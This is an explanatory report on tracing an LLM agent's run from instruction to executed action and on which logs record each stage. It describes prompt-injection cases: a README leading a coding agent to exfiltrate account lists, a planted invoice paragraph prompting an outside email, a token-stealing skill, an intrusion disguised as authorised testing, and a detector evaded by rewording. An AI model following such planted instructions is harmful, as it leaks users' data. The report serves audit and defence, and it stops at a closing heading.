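# Logging an LLM agent's run from instruction to executed action

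## What happens between an instruction and an executed action?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, where it can call tools and receive their results. A tool can be almost anything software can operate, such as a file reader, a database, a command line or a mail account. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their failures are no longer limited to the content they produce. When an agent does something it should not have, somebody has to work out how a request in ordinary language became an action on a real system.

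Several programs take part in that conversion, and they often belong to different organisations. The language model produces text. The harness is the program that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs the tool calls it contains. Another system, such as a mail service or a cloud platform, then carries out the request. Conventional logs mostly come from this last system, so they begin only when the conversion ends.

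### One step of the loop

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types an instruction, such as a request to add a diagram to a file, Codex places several items before it: definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model in use, a description of the sandbox (the limits on what the command-line tool may touch), any standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, and the current working directory. OpenAI's server adds a system message and sets the order of the first items. Each item, including the user's instruction, has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have.

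The model uses this context to generate either a final answer or a tool call, and it may write reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, first. In Bolin's example, the model returns a reasoning item, which contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block, and a call to the command-line tool with the command to run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, that reasoning text is something the model emitted, not an observation of the computation that produced the output.

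A tool call is a structured request. In the format Anthropic describes in *Handle tool calls*, it contains an identifier, the tool's name and an input object, which for a weather tool might hold a city and a temperature unit. Anthropic explains in *How tool use works* that the model only emits this request, while other code performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. If the model calls a tool to send an email, no email is sent until a program acts on the call.

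The harness now parses the call and applies whatever rules its operator has set. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets operators attach small programs, called hooks, at fixed points in the loop. Anthropic documents one kind that runs after the model writes the arguments and before the tool runs. This hook can allow the call, deny it, ask a person to decide or, in some settings, defer it. It can also rewrite the arguments, so someone reading the logs can't assume that the system executed the arguments the model wrote.

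Some calls never get past the harness. If a call lacks a required argument, the harness can return an error, and Anthropic expects its models to retry two or three times with corrections before giving up. A hook may also deny a call, or a person may decline it. The mail service or database never receives these calls, so it can't record them. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. The mail service receives one email, and the blocked attempt can be recorded only on the agent's side.

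If the call is not rejected, a program executes it, often by sending a network request to a service with the agent's own credentials. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the application around the model usually has no information about it until it finishes. A single command-line call can produce many events. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to find and fix a bug in an authentication module, which may lead to opening files, running a compiler and running tests. The operating system could log each of these activities separately.

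A tool provider sees less of an agent's run than the deployer, which operates the agent and serves it to users. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while the provider knows only those that concern its own service.

The result then enters the next context. In Codex, the harness attaches the call's identifier to its result, adds both to the end of the list and sends the whole list to the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user without making another call. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. The context at a late step may therefore not include everything that came before it, which makes the context harder to rebuild from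 the separate pieces.

### Results that act as instructions

Tool results enter the context as text, next to the instructions, and a model can treat them as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can write a query so that the engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. The roles in Codex's list assign priorities, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a tool result.

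Security researchers call the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, email, document or database record. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling a coding agent to download and build a C program whose README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. Although the user's instruction had not changed, the agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, using a command that looked like a necessary part of the build.

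### Logs, traces and spans

A log is a sequence of entries, normally timestamped, that a program writes as it runs. An execution record is the entry a system writes when it carries out or refuses a request. A cloud audit log contains a cloud provider's records of requests to its services, including the identity behind each request, the time and the outcome. Security teams often send these logs to SIEM (security information and event management) software, which gathers logs from many systems and searches them for signs of attack.

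A trace has more structure than an ordinary log, whose entries are related only by their order in time. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, builds traces out of spans. A span covers one unit of work and records its name, start and end times, attributes, and the identifier of its parent span, which is empty for the root span. A trace is the set of all spans triggered by a single logical operation, even across processes, networks or security zones. For an agent, that operation would be the run. The root span covers the user's request, and each model call and tool execution has its own span beneath it.

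A parent pointer shows that one step took place within another, but not what a step relied on. Nian and colleagues observe that readers of current traces have to infer this. For example, if an agent reads forty invoices and then sends an email, all forty-one tool spans may have the same parent, and nothing in the structure shows which invoice's text shaped the email.

### The invoice example

Suppose a user tells an agent to total the invoices in a folder and email the total to a colleague. The agent has tools for listing files, reading them and sending email. It instead emails the invoices as attachments to an address outside the company. The mail service records a successful send by the agent's service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. This record is accurate, but it would look the same if the company had wanted the invoices sent to that address.

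Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through a similar invented case, in which a firm's document agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each write their own log, and comparing the three shows that no valid permission covered the email. Even a complete set of logs doesn't show what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or intended. The invoice case depends on an earlier fact, namely where the request for that particular email came from.

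The instruction may have come from the user. Before the agent has sent anything, the user types a second message telling it to forget the total and send the invoices themselves to an outside address. The harness appends the message to the conversation, and the agent follows it. The user may or may not have been entitled to send the invoices there, but the agent did nothing unusual.

Or the user wrote nothing further, and one of the invoices contained a planted paragraph, perhaps in white type, with instructions for whoever processes the folder to forward its contents to the outside address for verification. The model receives this paragraph in the result of an ordinary file read. Such attacks are hard to block. *AttriGuard* (2026) separates injected goals that need an extra tool, such as a payment function during an email summary, from goals that the agent can reach with the tools its real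 task already requires. An operator can withhold a payment function from an agent that only summarises mail, but this agent needs to read invoices and send mail to do its job.

In the remaining history, nobody asked for the email to the outside address. That address appears on one invoice as the supplier's contact for billing questions. The model writes the mail call with that address as the recipient and the invoice files as attachments. The call is well formed, so the harness returns no error.

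| Stage | The user asked | Planted text asked | The model erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | A second message requests the outside email | Only the original task | Only the original task |
| File contents returned to the model | Ordinary invoices | One invoice contains the planted request | Ordinary invoices |
| Reasoning text | May refer to the second message | May refer to the planted request, or leave it out | May reveal the slip, or not |
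| Tool call | Send the invoices to the outside address | Identical | Identical |
| Harness's check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mail service's record | Successful send by the service account | Identical | Identical |

The user's request first appears in the user's messages, and the planted request first appears in a tool result. In the case of the model's own error, everything in the context fits the original task, and the departure from that task first appears in the model's output. The tool call and its arguments are identical in all three cases, so a company that logged only tool calls, even in full, could not tell the cases apart.

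A complete record of the context would be much more useful. An investigator could look for the second message or the planted paragraph and, if neither was there, conclude that the model made an error. The investigator would have to read the text around the outside address, not just search for it, because the address appears in the context in all three cases, whether in the user's request, the attacker's request, or a harmless line on an invoice. Concluding that the model made an error also requires a record with no gaps, because a missing file could have contained the planted paragraph.

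Finding a planted paragraph in the model's logged input does not prove that it caused the mistake, since the model may have ignored it and made the same mistake anyway. Wang and colleagues treat the claim that an input changed the outcome as an inference, which the log alone does not contain but an investigator can test by rerunning the step without that input. The model's reasoning text can suggest which inputs mattered, but a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

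The harness could also be at fault. The model might fill in the colleague's address and the attachment correctly, and a badly written hook might then replace both with the wrong ones. The mail service would again record a successful send, but the request it received would differ from the model's tool call. A company that had kept the call and the request could find the fault by comparing them.

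## Which stages do cloud and security logs record?

A company that deploys an agent usually already has several kinds of log running, each recording a particular kind of event, such as a cloud service receiving a request, a process starting, or a network connection opening. These logs do not record the agent receiving an instruction or writing a tool call. Those earlier stages appear only if someone has turned on an extra log or a program happens to print them.

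### Cloud audit logs

CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes an event when a service receives a request, whether from a person using the web console or from a program. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each event describes a single request, with its action, time, parameters and the caller's identity, and the log files hold events in no specific order. In the sample event in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, a user turns logging on, and the user-agent field indicates that the request came from Amazon's command-line tool. The caller's software supplies that field, so it is only a hint about which program made the request.

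CloudTrail separates management events, which mostly concern the configuration of resources, from data events, which concern operations on or in those resources, such as reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage. It logs management events by default but not data events, because there are often very many data events and AWS charges extra for them. If the invoices in the running example were stored in S3, a default trail wouldn't record the agent reading them.

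AWS classes ordinary calls to models on Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies, as management events, so CloudTrail records them without any setup. In a sample event from AWS, the parameters contain only the model's name and the response field is empty. When the model streams its answer, a second event adds the token counts, which in one sample are 18,694 tokens in and 356 out. An investigator can tell from these counts that the context was long, but not what was in it. Calls to an agent hosted on Bedrock are data events, which CloudTrail records only if an operator selects them.

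Two other kinds of data event come closer to recording the missing stages. Bedrock's guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs, and their events record the verdict, such as that a filter blocked violent content, but not the text that triggered it. AgentCore Gateway, a server that AWS runs between agents and their tools, produces the other kind. The sample event in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* shows that a tool was called and gives its name, but "REDACTED" replaces both the arguments and the result. For the invoice agent, such an event would show that it called the mail tool, but not the recipient. The event also includes request identifiers from the service behind the gateway, which could help an investigator find the matching record there.

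CloudTrail also omits a request's parameters entirely when they exceed 100 KB, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, makes a similar division. Its activity log automatically records changes to resources, such as the creation of a model deployment. Resource logs cover operations inside a resource, including calls to a model. Packt's *Unlocking Creativity with Azure OpenAI* notes that Azure stores resource logs only after an operator creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies the types of log and where to send them.

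Google Cloud always writes Admin Activity logs, which cover configuration changes. Its Data Access logs cover calls to models on Vertex AI, Google's model platform, as well as reads and writes of users' data. Data Access logs are off by default for almost every service, and the main exception is the data warehouse BigQuery. An entry holds the caller's account and network address, the method, the resource and the outcome of the permission check.

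All three clouds can record requests they refuse as well as those they carry out. If the invoice agent tried to read a folder it didn't have permission to read, the cloud's logs could include that attempt, but they would not include a call that the harness blocked.

### The invoice email in an audit log

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, security researcher Matt Graeber staged a case very close to the invoice example and traced it through Microsoft's logs. Entra is Microsoft's identity service, and Agent ID is the part that gives agents their own identities. Graeber had a registered agent identity send an email from his own account to an outside address, with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail system, Exchange, produced the first record. The table applies that record's main fields to the invoice agent.

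| Field in the Exchange record | What it would hold for the invoice email |
|---|---|
| CreationTime | The time of the event |
| Workload and Operation | Exchange, Send |
| ResultStatus | Succeeded |
| UserId | The account the agent acted for or under |
| AgentId and AgentBlueprintId | The agent's identity and the template behind it, if the company registered the agent |
| ClientIP | The network address that Exchange saw |
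| ActorInfoString | The client software |
| Recipients | The outside address |
| Subject and SizeInBytes | The subject line and the size of the message |
| ClientRequestId and UniqueTokenId | Identifiers that also appear in other Microsoft logs |

The record is detailed enough to raise an alarm about the recipient, but it has no field for the user's instruction, the invoices the agent read, the model's reasoning text or the call as the model wrote it. It would also lack a hook's decision to allow the call.

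Graeber used the last two identifiers to find related records. The address in the Exchange record belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't show where the request came from. The log of Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which the email was sent, held the same request identifier and the true address. The token identifier led to a sign-in record from 20 seconds before the email, which gave the agent's display name, the user it acted for and its permissions, including permission to send mail. A fourth record, from about 21 minutes before the email, showed the user's consent to let the agent act for him. That consent covered the agent in general and didn't mention this email. None of the four records contains the instruction.

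The records also don't show whether a language model composed the request. The client in Graeber's test identified itself as PowerShell, a scripting tool. A script using the agent's credentials could leave the same identity fields as a model-driven harness.

### Kubernetes, containers and processes

Many companies run agents in containers, which are isolated packages of a program and the files it needs, and use Kubernetes to manage containers across a cluster of machines. Requests to inspect or change the cluster go through the API server, whose records make up the Kubernetes audit log. An entry can hold the account, action, object, source address, time and response code. The operator's audit policy determines whether it also holds the request and response bodies. Without a policy, the API server writes no audit events.

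This log is useful when an agent's task is to operate the cluster. If an agent deletes a deployment, an entry can show which account made the request and whether the server allowed it. If the agent opens a command shell inside a running container, the entry shows the request that opened the shell but not the commands typed into it. The invoice agent would barely appear in this log, even if it runs in a container that Kubernetes started, because reading files and calling a mail service don't involve the API server.

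Container output is everything a program prints to its two standard output streams. Kubernetes saves each line with a timestamp and the name of the stream, but adds no other structure. The output can cover nearly every stage if the harness prints each prompt and tool call, but almost none if it prints only "request complete". By default, Kubernetes keeps only the latest five files of about 10 MB each for a container, and it removes them when it deletes the container's pod (the group of containers it runs in). A company that wants to keep the output longer has to copy it elsewhere.

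Process records start when the operating system runs a program. If an administrator adds a rule, the Linux audit system can log each such event with the program's path, arguments, user and parent process. Windows has an equivalent event, but it leaves out the command line unless an administrator turns on a separate setting. Commercial endpoint detection software collects similar data, often along with file changes and network connections.

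How much process logging captures depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent works largely through a command line, so the compiler and tests in Zheng and colleagues' example would each produce a process record, with a chain of parent processes leading back to the harness. Each record contains the arguments as executed, after any rewriting by a hook. The invoice agent may leave only one record, created when the harness started, because its tools for reading files and sending mail can be functions within that process, and calling a function doesn't start a new program. Kernel-level tools built for agents capture more, and are better discussed with the problem of matching calls to events.

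### Network and application logs

Network flow logs typically record each connection's two addresses and ports, protocol, packet and byte counts, start and end times, and whether the firewall accepted the traffic. Cloud providers offer these logs as an option. Logs of domain-name lookups add the names of the hosts that a machine tried to reach.

For the invoice agent, a flow log would show traffic to the model provider and to the mail service. It would not show the outside recipient as a destination, because the agent connects to the mail service, which then delivers the message. Encryption hides the content of both connections. Some companies route traffic through a proxy that decrypts and inspects it. Such a proxy could record prompts and tool calls if it is configured to keep request bodies as well as addresses.

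Ordinary application logs contain whatever a program's developers chose to record. A web server usually logs the time, the client's address, the path, the status code and the size of the response, but not the request body. By default, the PostgreSQL database logs a statement's text only if the statement causes an error, so it would not log the text of an agent's successful query. Some applications log much more, including full requests. For a tool that runs outside the major clouds, the application log may be the only record of execution.

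The harness is also an application, and it handles every stage. What it reports depends on its instrumentation, which is a separate topic from the conventional log sources covered here. SIEM software doesn't supply the stages these sources miss, because it depends on them for its data.

### Optional logs of model requests and responses

Cloud providers that host models can also log the models' inputs and outputs. These logs come closest to recording the missing stages, because they can include both the context and the tool call. All three large providers leave this logging off by default.

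AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that Amazon's feature, model invocation logging, is disabled by default and, once enabled, collects the full request and response for supported calls in one account and Region. Each entry also includes the time, the caller's identity, the model, the token counts and any tags the caller attached. For the invoice agent, the request at the last step would include the user's messages and the text of the files the harness had returned to the model, including the planted paragraph. The response would include the mail call with its arguments and any reasoning text the model returned.

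Three of the settings could leave holes in this record:

- The operator chooses which kinds of data to log. If the harness passes the invoices as documents through Converse, one of Bedrock's interfaces, AWS logs them only where the operator has enabled image logging and delivery to S3. With text alone enabled, the file that contained the planted paragraph could be missing.
- An entry holds request and response bodies of up to 100 KB each. AWS stores larger ones as separate files in S3, so a customer who sends logs only to its other destination, CloudWatch, needs to add an S3 location for them. At a rough four characters per token, the 18,694-token request in the CloudTrail sample comes to about 75 KB, and a somewhat longer run would pass the limit.
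- Invocation logging covers one Bedrock address, called bedrock-runtime. It does not currently capture calls through another, bedrock-mantle, even when the two offer the same interfaces. CloudTrail does record calls through the second address, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains, so a company could find that a call took place and have no copy of its content.

Invocation logs and CloudTrail events both include a request identifier. AWS explains that the service being called generates CloudTrail's identifier, so an operator should be able to join the two records of one model call, and can confirm the match with a test call. The shared identifier links a prompt only to the record that somebody called a model. When the harness later asks the mail service to send the message, it makes a new request to a different service, with a new identifier, so the operator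 needs another way to link the tool call to the email.

Azure's own resource logs don't contain prompts, even when an operator has turned the logs on. A test in the blog Journey of the Geek (2023) found that they recorded the time, operation and status of each call, but no prompt or response text. They also masked part of the caller's network address. The logs didn't identify the caller at first, but Microsoft had added an account identifier by January 2024. Elastic, whose software collects these logs, also says they omit prompts and outputs.

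A customer who wants the text of prompts and completions can place Azure API Management, a gateway product, in front of the model. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* describes how to set up the logging and suggests auditing and debugging among its uses. The gateway writes these entries to a separate log category from its ordinary traffic records, and a correlation identifier links the two. That identifier belongs to the gateway, so it doesn't by itself link an entry to the activity log or to the action the agent took later. Calls that a harness makes directly to the model appear in neither category.

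Google's equivalent on Vertex AI is request-response logging, which writes to a BigQuery table. Customers enable it per model and can choose to log only a fraction of requests. Sampling is reasonable for monitoring quality, but it undermines an investigation that needs complete context. The table has its own request identifiers, and an investigator shouldn't assume that they match entries in the Cloud Audit Logs, especially as the Data Access log may have been off.

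These provider logs don't cover calls to models hosted elsewhere. If a harness runs on AWS but calls OpenAI or Anthropic directly, its prompts bypass Bedrock, and CloudTrail lacks even a basic record of the model call.

### Whose identity the record holds

An execution record normally identifies who made a request by account name, but for agents "who" is less clear. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that the user who asked for a task, the program that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different entities. A log with one identity field can record only one of them.

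If the agent acts with the user's own token, the record names the user and may not show that an agent was involved. The AWS MCP Server works this way. AWS notes that it uses the caller's credentials and needs the same permissions as a direct request. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.)

A shared service account hides who triggered an action. Teleport, which sells an identity product for this situation, describes agents whose tools run as functions under one AWS role, so CloudTrail shows the role and not the person. If twenty employees used the invoice agent under one account, the mail record would be the same whoever triggered the email, and the company would need the harness's records to find out whose conversation led to it.

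The log can also contain the name of someone who had no part in the run. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), another vendor's account, describes agents on Microsoft's platform that access other services using the identity of the person who built them. A user with few privileges could start such an agent, and the service's log would contain the builder's name.

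Some CloudTrail fields can help trace a request to the session, user or resource behind it. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a request made under a temporary role carries the session's name, and an administrator can require callers to state a source identity, which stays with the requests they make under the role. For customers of Amazon's single sign-on service, another field identifies the user on whose behalf a request was made. A separate field can identify the function or other resource that received the credentials. These fields help most when the harness opens a separate session for each user. If it serves everyone from one session, all their requests will carry the same source identity.

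More recently, AWS has introduced two labels that mark the agent itself. Its managed MCP servers attach them to the requests they pass on. One label shows that a request came through such a server, and the other identifies the server. The labels are mainly for access control. A company can, for example, let a person delete files but deny the same deletion when it comes through an agent. *CloudTrail*, an AWS training exercise, shows how to find such a label in audit events. Only servers that AWS operates add the labels automatically, so requests an agent makes through a company's own MCP server or an ordinary script don't carry them by default.

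In Entra, an agentType field now distinguishes an agent's identity, the blueprint it was created from, and a user account created for an agent. Microsoft defines the value "notAgentic" as a standard app, user or service principal (an application's account). If a company built its agent before Agent ID existed and gave it an ordinary service principal, Entra will mark it as not agentic, however much a language model controls it.

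The new fields also take some work to use. Agent sign-ins can appear in any of four sign-in logs, depending on the permissions involved. Graeber had to infer from a combination of two values that his agent was acting for a user, because Microsoft provides no field that records this. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't handle the new values until somebody updates them.

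With all of these fields, the invoice company could learn which agent sent the email and which employee it was acting for. That makes the search for the right conversation much narrower. But the identity fields would be the same whether the request for the email came from the employee or from a planted paragraph.

### Microsoft's audit records for Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has its own audit record type. Each record includes the user, the time, the application, message identifiers and a list of files and other resources that Copilot used to answer. It can also flag a suspected prompt injection. The record does not include the text of the prompt and response, which Microsoft stores in the user's mailbox, where authorised compliance staff can search for it.

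This covers more of the chain than most audit logs because it includes what the assistant read. If Copilot had handled the invoices, the record could list the invoice with the planted paragraph. An investigator could then open that file, provided nobody had changed or deleted it since.

The list of files has not always been complete. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could, under some conditions, summarise a file without the audit record listing it. According to Korman, Microsoft accepted the report, rated the flaw important and fixed it that month, but did not plan to notify customers. His account is the main evidence that Microsoft confirmed the flaw. In records from before the fix, a file's absence from the list is weak evidence that Copilot never read it.

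### Coverage by stage

In the table, "recorded" means the source logs the information by default, "optional" means an operator or developer has to set up logging for it, and "absent" means the source doesn't contain it. Context includes the user's instruction and the tool results returned to the model. The entries for reasoning text assume that the model returns some.

| Log source | Context | Reasoning text | Tool call | Harness's check | Executed action |
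|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Absent | Absent | Optional: tool name only, through AgentCore Gateway | Absent | Recorded for management events, optional for data events |
| Azure activity and resource logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recorded for changes to resources, optional for operations inside them |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recorded for configuration changes, mostly optional for data access |
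| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit records | Recorded in part: files used, without prompt text | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recorded in part: the interaction and resources used |
| Kubernetes audit log | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: requests to the cluster only |
| Container output | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Process and endpoint records | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: programs started, not calls within a process |
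| Network flow logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: connections only |
| Logs of the application that a tool calls | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional: varies by application |
| Bedrock model invocation logs | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Azure API Management language-model logs | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Vertex AI request-response logs | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |

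## Why does most logging begin at execution?

One explanation is that CloudTrail, the Linux audit system and most other conventional log sources are older than LLM agents. They record requests from people and ordinary programs, and a company could usually learn the reason for a request by asking the person or reading the program's code. Other explanations concern who writes the log, what security software can handle and what storage costs. The evidence is much better for some explanations than for others.

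### The reasons used to be in the code

*In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do* (Chase, 2026) uses a web form as an example. A developer can read every step in the function that handles the form: check the inputs, check who the user is, call another service. The same input takes the same path each time, so a short log entry and the code together explain most of what happened. By contrast, Chase's sample agent code names only a model, three tools and a system prompt. The model's output during the run determines which tool is called and when the run stops, and it may be different next time.

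In the invoice example, the harness's code would be the same whether the outside email came from the user, a planted paragraph or the model's own error. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent's instructions as a kind of source code that is created at run time, so a tool that examines programs without running them can't predict what the agent will do.

The contrast is fair but slightly oversimplified. Ordinary programs also depend on data and settings that aren't in their code, which is why developers add debugging logs. An administrator using a web console also has no source code that explains their actions. Audit logs never recorded the administrator's reasons either, but an investigator could ask for them. The historical explanation is inferred from how software works, not from evidence of what the designers of these logs intended. Chase's company, LangChain, also sells tracing software.

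### The system that acts writes the record

A mail service or database writes its log when a request arrives. By then the harness has reduced the conversation to the contents of the request, which for an email are a recipient, a subject and some attachments, and the service has no access to the rest. This is the best supported cause, because it follows from how requests work and anyone can confirm it by looking at a log record.

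*ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for companies' agents, suggests that the program hosting the agent could send the original prompt and reasoning context with each tool call, perhaps in a new MCP field, so that a gateway could inspect them. The receiving system would still depend on the agent's side to report them honestly.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that security rules are harder to enforce on agents than on conventional computers. A conventional computer has layers, each with its own information. For example, the operating system can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser decides which cookies to send to which website. An agent turns a very general instruction into low-level tool calls without comparable layers in between. The argument also applies to logging, because a component can't record information it doesn't have.

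Even logs designed for agents commonly include inputs, outputs and timings but less often reasoning or permissions, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies. The review attributes this to the effort involved. Software can observe an operation directly, but somebody has to deliberately expose the reasoning and permissions and attach them to the right action.

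### Separate owners, separate logs

The chat product, the harness, the model provider and the tool service may belong to four different companies, each with its own log. Nian and colleagues warn that there may be no single party that holds the complete trace, and they consider combining several parties' partial records into one audit an open research problem. People also copy an agent's output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip out the details of the run that produced it.

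Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that logs collected from both ends of an exchange also have to record which participants were involved and how they were related, and that current approaches do this inconsistently.

Ownership can also be a problem within one company. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog, a monitoring vendor, looked for AI applications outside its approved infrastructure. It found agents and other programs that sent requests to providers such as OpenAI without passing through a gateway, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them.

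This explains why no single log covers the whole chain unless someone designs it to, but not why a company that runs its own harness would keep so little. The missing stages all pass through the harness, apart from any reasoning that the model provider withholds, so the company could save them.

### Short records and long prompts

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) observes that SIEM software developed around events such as a failed login, a suspicious network connection or a new process. These events fit into short records with fixed fields, which a detection rule can compare. In an agent's trace, the model's name, the span type and the parent pointer have fixed fields, but the user's question and the contents of a file are free text. A simple rule can check whether a recipient's address is outside the company, but it can't easily check whether a paragraph asks for something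 different from the original task.

Prompts are also long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 512 bytes per event for one kind of audit log. The 18,694-token request in AWS's sample, at roughly 75 KB, is almost 150 times larger. Logs of full requests grow even faster when the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a run takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, or about 8 KB. The last request is about 320 KB, but a log that copies every request in full holds about 6.6 MB, because it stores the first items 40 times.

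Levine and colleagues report that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer and quadrupled at the 90th percentile. System prompts made up 69% of the input tokens in the traces Datadog analysed.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes avoiding the size problem by keeping the full text in a separate store and logging short records that contain identifiers, labels and a hash (a short digest that changes if the text changes). A thousand such records would take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full text. Security software could search the short records, and an investigator could retrieve the full text when needed.

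Confidentiality concerns are harder to eliminate through better design. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal information in the prompts and outputs of Datadog's own agents. Even without privacy rules, a company may have good reason not to copy such text into a system that many analysts can search.

These obstacles are real, but there is less evidence that they are why companies leave prompts out of their logs. The cloud providers leave prompt logging off by default, but cost would explain that as well as these obstacles would.

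### What companies pay to keep logs

The main figures on cost come from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Dynatrace (2026) in January and February 2026. The respondents were 450 senior leaders responsible for log management at companies with annual revenues of at least $750 million. Half estimated that their organisations discarded or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Dynatrace's *How AI workloads are changing what logs must deliver* attributes this to managing costs. Respondents put their average spending on logging at nearly $2.5 million a year, and 67% said that their existing tools cost more than they were worth.

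AI increases the cost of logging. Dynatrace reports that log volume rose by an average of 93% over the previous year and attributes the rise to AI workloads. One in five organisations had growth above 150%.

Dynatrace sells logging products and uses its account of the survey to recommend the kind of unified platform it offers. Its *AI is rewriting the rules of modern log management* (2026) makes clear that the 86% is the respondents' own estimate, not a measurement of their systems. The figure applies only to the half of respondents who reported discarding logs, although one line in the company's announcement leaves out that qualification.

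More importantly, the figure covers logs in general. It is reasonable evidence that large companies discard logs to save money, but it doesn't show that they discard agents' prompts, or that they would keep those prompts if storage were cheaper. Much of the discarded material could be repetitive entries of no use to an investigator.

The people who decide which logs to discard are often not the people who will need them. According to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, platform, observability or cost-control teams usually manage log collection and retention, and have spending targets to meet. An intrusion may go unnoticed for months, and by then those teams may have deleted the entries that security staff want.

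The delay from recording is a much smaller problem, at least in the one test that Nian and colleagues report. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and writes a signed record before the tool runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls. They compare this with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis themselves, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

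### Does harmful purpose appear before the event?

Azarafrooz argues that logging downstream events is the wrong starting point for agents. Security software used to wait for events because it had nothing earlier to inspect, but an agent often receives the plan in ordinary language. If a prompt asks it to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to a certain web address, the attempted theft is visible before the agent opens the file.

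He supports this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose that an attacker's goal shapes the prompt, the prompt shapes what the agent executes, and the execution shapes the log. Write I(goal; X) for the mutual information between the goal and X, meaning how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about the goal. Then

I(goal; prompt) ≥ I(goal; execution) ≥ I(goal; log).

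Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any. The log may show a file read and a web request without showing that the agent did one in order to do the other.

The inequality holds only if the goal affects each stage through the one before it, and attackers can bypass stages. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill (an add-on containing instructions and commands) for Claude Code. While Claude Code was preparing the skill's text for the model, a command in the skill fetched a login token and sent it to the attacker. The model then refused to run the skill, but the attacker already had the token. A log of prompts and responses would have contained the refusal but no sign of the theft.

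A prompt's stated purpose can also be false. Azarafrooz cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In it, an agent carried out roughly 80–90% of an intrusion after attackers passed the work off as authorised security testing and split it into steps that each looked harmless.

A detector may miss evidence of an attack even when it is in the prompts. Azarafrooz built 26 artificial attacks, each spread over many sessions, and gave a Claude model all the incoming messages in order. It flagged 23. He then had another Claude model reword the sessions to look like authorised work while keeping the concrete details of the attack, and the detector flagged 13. A version that saw only up to 50 high-ranking messages did better, flagging 19. These are small samples of synthetic data, and Azarafrooz advises readers to treat every number as directional. He uses SIEM only as an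 analogy and didn't test one, so the experiment doesn't compare prompts with execution logs.

The argument still gives a company good reason to keep the agent's input, as long as "input" includes tool results. In the invoice example, the planted paragraph reaches the model after one event, the harness reading the file, but before the harmful one. If the model simply picks the wrong address, there is no harmful purpose to find at any stage.

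### The case for relying on execution records

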